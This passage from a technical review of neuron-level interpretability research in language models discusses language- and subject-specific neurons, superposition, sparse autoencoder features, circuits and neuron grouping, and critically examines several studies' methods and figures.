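| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

Masking code neurons lowered accuracy the most in every model, even though the problems are in English prose. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell to 5.3%, compared with 29.3% with random neurons masked. The smaller differences are unreliable because there were only 150 problems. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, masking random neurons appeared to raise accuracy by 5.3 points.

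Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on neurons selective for code. A narrower explanation is that many "code neurons" may respond to the digits, symbols and fixed sequences of steps that code and arithmetic share. The share measure cannot distinguish these explanations, because mathematics was not among the groups compared with code.

### Was the damage to school subjects really flat?

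Armstrong and colleagues found that masking a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points more than random masking did, depending on the model. On the other subjects, the extra loss was 3.1 to 7.6 points. They report a ratio between the two of no more than 2.4 in any model, but their averages imply at least 3.9 for the model with the 3.1-point loss, so one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, the neurons were partly specific to their subjects, though far less than the language neurons were to their languages. The results therefore don't support the researchers' description of the effects as flat and no different from random masking.

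Masking the elementary science neurons harmed performance on every subject, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to those neurons' role in general question answering. That explains some of the damage to other subjects, but not why masking a subject's neurons harms that subject more on average.

The share measure also makes subject neurons harder to find than language neurons, because most tokens in a biology question are ordinary English, while every token in a Chinese text is Chinese. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on biological terms, which make up 5% of the tokens in biology questions, and 0.1 on everything else. Its average is 0.145 on biology and 0.1 on each of three other subjects. Its share for biology is therefore only 33%, far below 60%, although it responds ten times as strongly to biological terms as to other tokens.

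Armstrong and colleagues argue that models develop separate neurons only where the training data divides into separate sets of tokens, as it does between languages. This fits the evidence that language-specific neurons respond mainly to written form. But Armstrong and colleagues did not vary the training data, and the dilution of subject-specific words could produce much of the same contrast.

### Averages and single questions

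QRNCA's results agree with this contrast more than its developers' talk of subject regions suggests, because the neurons it found overlap more between subjects than between languages. The developers, Chen, Dejl and Toni, also conclude that single neurons often hold concepts from several subjects.

The remaining conflict arises largely because the two methods measure different things. Armstrong and colleagues average a neuron's activity over many questions, while QRNCA estimates its contribution to one answer. A neuron that is equally active in every subject can still be decisive for one biology question if later layers use its output there. A neuron can also respond strongly to biological terms without affecting which option the model picks.

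*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive attribution for each task. These sets overlapped more between tasks from the same cognitive domain than between tasks from different domains. Ablating a domain's neurons lowered accuracy on its own tasks far more than on others. This is evidence that groups of neurons specialise by kind of task, which they could do without storing any particular fact.

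*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that removing the top 10% of neurons for a domain greatly reduced performance on that domain's tasks, while removing the same number of low-ranked neurons reduced it only slightly. Each domain's set included neurons shared with other domains, so the result shows that the domain's tasks depend on these neurons, but not that the neurons are specific to that domain.

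Computing subject shares for the neurons that QRNCA selects would help settle the dispute. High shares would mean that attribution finds subject neurons too few or too rarely active to stand out in the averages. Shares near 25% would mean that the neurons behind a biology answer are mostly general neurons that happen to matter for that question.

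## Are single neurons the right unit to study?

Single neurons are a practical unit for tracing how a model produces an output, but many have no single clear meaning. The main alternative is to train a second network to find "features", which are directions in a layer's vector space that can each involve many neurons. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they only approximate what the model computes.

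### When top examples mislead

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can produce clear but unrelated labels for the same neuron, depending on which collection of texts is used. They ranked sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated single units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

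Many other units behaved in the same way. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of units, compared with 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the vector space also gave patterns 82% of the time, although there was no reason to expect them to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together, and that each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with a shared subject.

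These units are the 768 entries of the vector that BERT produces for a marker at the start of the sentence, not MLP neurons. An MLP neuron has its own nonlinear step, which makes it a special direction, so the result for random directions may not apply to it.

Studying a neuron on only one kind of text can miss part of what it does. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found an MLP neuron that contributes to addition mainly when the sum ends in 1, but its automatic description, based on ordinary text, mentions only the word "and" before lists.

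### Superposition

A neuron may have several meanings because the network stores more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five features in a vector with two entries and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

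Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If one feature is active with a strength of 1, its two neighbours appear at cos 72°, or 0.31, and the other two at cos 144°, or −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative offset can remove the small positive ones. But if two non-neighbouring features are both active with a strength of 1, each appears at 0.19, while the inactive feature between them appears at 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time.

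A vector with more dimensions can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover such features. It learns to rebuild a layer's vector x from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

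z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction, x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while limiting how many features are active at once. Some autoencoders enforce this limit by keeping only the k largest entries of z.

The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so the features leave out some of what the model computes. The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, related networks that imitate an MLP layer, and found that many transcoder features track a single neuron. When they retrained the transcoders from different random weights, only these features recurred. The weights of the other features stayed close to their random starting values, which suggests that those features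 may reveal less about the model than they seem to.

### Language-specific features

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted LAPE to autoencoder features. The main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. The autoencoders were for the outputs of its MLP layers, with 131,072 features per layer and at most 32 active on each token. A feature counted as specific to one of 15 languages if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and if the feature's activation probability was less than half as high in every other language.

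Only 540 of about 2.1 million features qualified, an average of 36 per language. Most were in the middle to late layers, as they were in two Gemma 2 models. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

Andrylie and colleagues tested whether the features were interpretable by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some features covered only part of a language, such as one for conversational English and another for formal English. Others were active in more than one language, including one selected for Japanese that was also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, so features can be polysemantic too.

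Andrylie and colleagues then changed all of a language's features at once, in every layer:

x_new = x + α z_max d

Here d is a feature's direction, z_max is its highest activation in the test texts, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. At α = −0.2, perplexity rose mainly in the target language. At α = 0.2, perplexity hardly changed in the target language but could rise sharply in other languages. When the model wrote without a prompt, activating a language's features made it use that language more often, but strong interventions also made the text less coherent. Changing the English features had little effect on perplexity. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be more specialised, and may therefore activate too rarely to pass the 10% threshold.

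Suppressing LAPE neurons had a weaker effect than suppressing features, and the effect was less confined to the target language. Andrylie and colleagues take this as evidence that features are more monosemantic, but the comparison has two weaknesses. They required each feature to be specific to one language, while LAPE also accepts neurons shared by several, so the neurons' effects were bound to spread more. They also scaled each neuron's output weights by its gate output alone, ignoring the up-projection. If a neuron's up-projection is usually negative, the neuron normally subtracts its output weights, so an intervention meant to suppress it would strengthen its effect.

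Andrylie and colleagues also compared features with neurons by counting how many of each language's features or neurons were active in a text and using the counts to identify its language. In Llama 3.2 1B, features did almost as well as fastText, a standard text classifier, while neurons did poorly. In Gemma 2, features and neurons did about equally well.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured performance, m, as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They then ranked units by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and computed two scores:

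faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the performance of the intact model, and m_none is its performance with every unit of the kind being tested mean-ablated. m_circuit is its performance with only the circuit left intact, and m_rest is its performance with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m_full is 4.2, m_none is 0.2, m_circuit is 3.8 and m_rest is 0.6. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. If other neurons duplicated the circuit's work, faithfulness could still be high, but completeness would also be high.

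Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoder features, but they used the entries of each MLP layer's output in place of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations (the product of gate output and up-projection), before the down-projection W_D combines them. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the nonlinear step makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but not with individual output entries. Each neuron's output weights can also affect all 4,096 entries of the layer's output, so preserving one neuron's effect may require thousands of entries.

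Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients for attribution. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits built from neuron activations were again far smaller than those built from output entries, and close in size to those built from autoencoder features.

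These 200 neurons do not perform the task alone, because the attention layers keep running. Mean ablation also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the circuit may leave out neurons the model needs for both singular and plural verbs.

A small circuit can also contain neurons with several meanings. One of the most important neurons in the agreement circuit has strongly positive activations on the English word "it" and strongly negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

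Some single neurons have a large and easily interpreted effect. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-trained model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling one neuron in layer 23. The same neuron matters for many states, so it seems to help the model name capitals in general rather than store a particular one.

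### Opposites in nine languages

Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each neuron, they measured how well its attribution score separated the six prompts in one language from the 48 in the others. Hundreds of neurons separated languages well, many of them perfectly. These neurons occurred throughout the network, with a large peak in the final layers. One neuron in the last layer had an average attribution of about 24% of the output score on Hindi prompts and almost none on the others. But Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself.

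Perfect separation is easier here than it sounds. The six prompts in a language differ only in the word whose opposite the model must give, so a neuron that responds to any other word in the prompt could perfectly separate them from the prompts in other languages. One neuron that did so for English has an automatically generated description that refers to "Answer", a word in the English prompt.

Far fewer neurons, only tens, distinguished the word's meaning, such as "hot", or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. The neurons for meanings were in the early and middle layers, and those for scales were in the middle layers.

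### Describing groups of neurons

Even a circuit of a few hundred neurons is hard to understand one neuron at a time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups neurons automatically and has a language model describe each group. It estimates how much each input token contributed to the activation of each neuron in a circuit, and how much that neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then compares two neurons by taking the harmonic mean of their input and output similarities, which is high only if both are high. For example, an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

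They tested this on the questions about state capitals, dividing the neurons into 64 groups. In the Dallas example, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These changes match the labels, but zeroing most groups had little effect.

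The researchers tested the descriptions on eight hand-assembled groups. A language model tried to predict each group's scores from the group's description, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with the true scores. For inputs, descriptions by a human expert and by a language model did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For outputs, the language model's descriptions did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. This comparison favors the language model because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

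Groups may be easier to understand than single neurons, but they are specific to a task. The method compares neurons only on the prompts it is given, so the same neuron could end up in a different group if the questions were different.

### What this means for the three types

The single neuron is a reasonable unit for studying entropy neurons. The proposed mechanism concerns one neuron's output weights, and researchers have tested it by ablating neurons one at a time. But a neuron's effect also depends on what other parts of the network have written in the same direction.

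Autoencoders can detect this mechanism too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. A few of its features read from directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, and changing some of them shifted the output entropy much more than changing random features did. These features were hard to interpret from the tokens that activated them, as one might expect if they track confidence rather than content.

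Most evidence for language-specific neurons is about sets of neurons, because researchers usually switch off or amplify hundreds or thousands at once. If switching off a set damages a model's French but not its other languages, the set as a whole matters for French. A few neurons might cause most of the damage, or each might contribute a little to a signal that none of them carries alone. The second seems more likely in large models, since switching off a single French neuron barely affected the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

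QRNCA also changes all 13 to 15 of a question's neurons at once, so its results do not show that each neuron contributes to the answer. Those neurons are probably only part of what produces the answer. When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, after excluding 12 that appeared in every task's circuits. The two methods use different models and thresholds, so the counts are not directly comparable. Ablating QRNCA's neurons one at a time would show whether a few of them account for most of the effect.

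*The Knowledge Microscope* similarly argues that knowledge neurons have a limited effect on a model's answers because a fact may be spread over many neurons, some of which contribute very little. In its tests, autoencoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and more monosemantic. The features with the most influence on factual answers came from the residual stream after the MLP layer, which also contains the output of attention and earlier layers. Their advantage may therefore come partly from where the autoencoder is applied, not only from using features instead of neurons.
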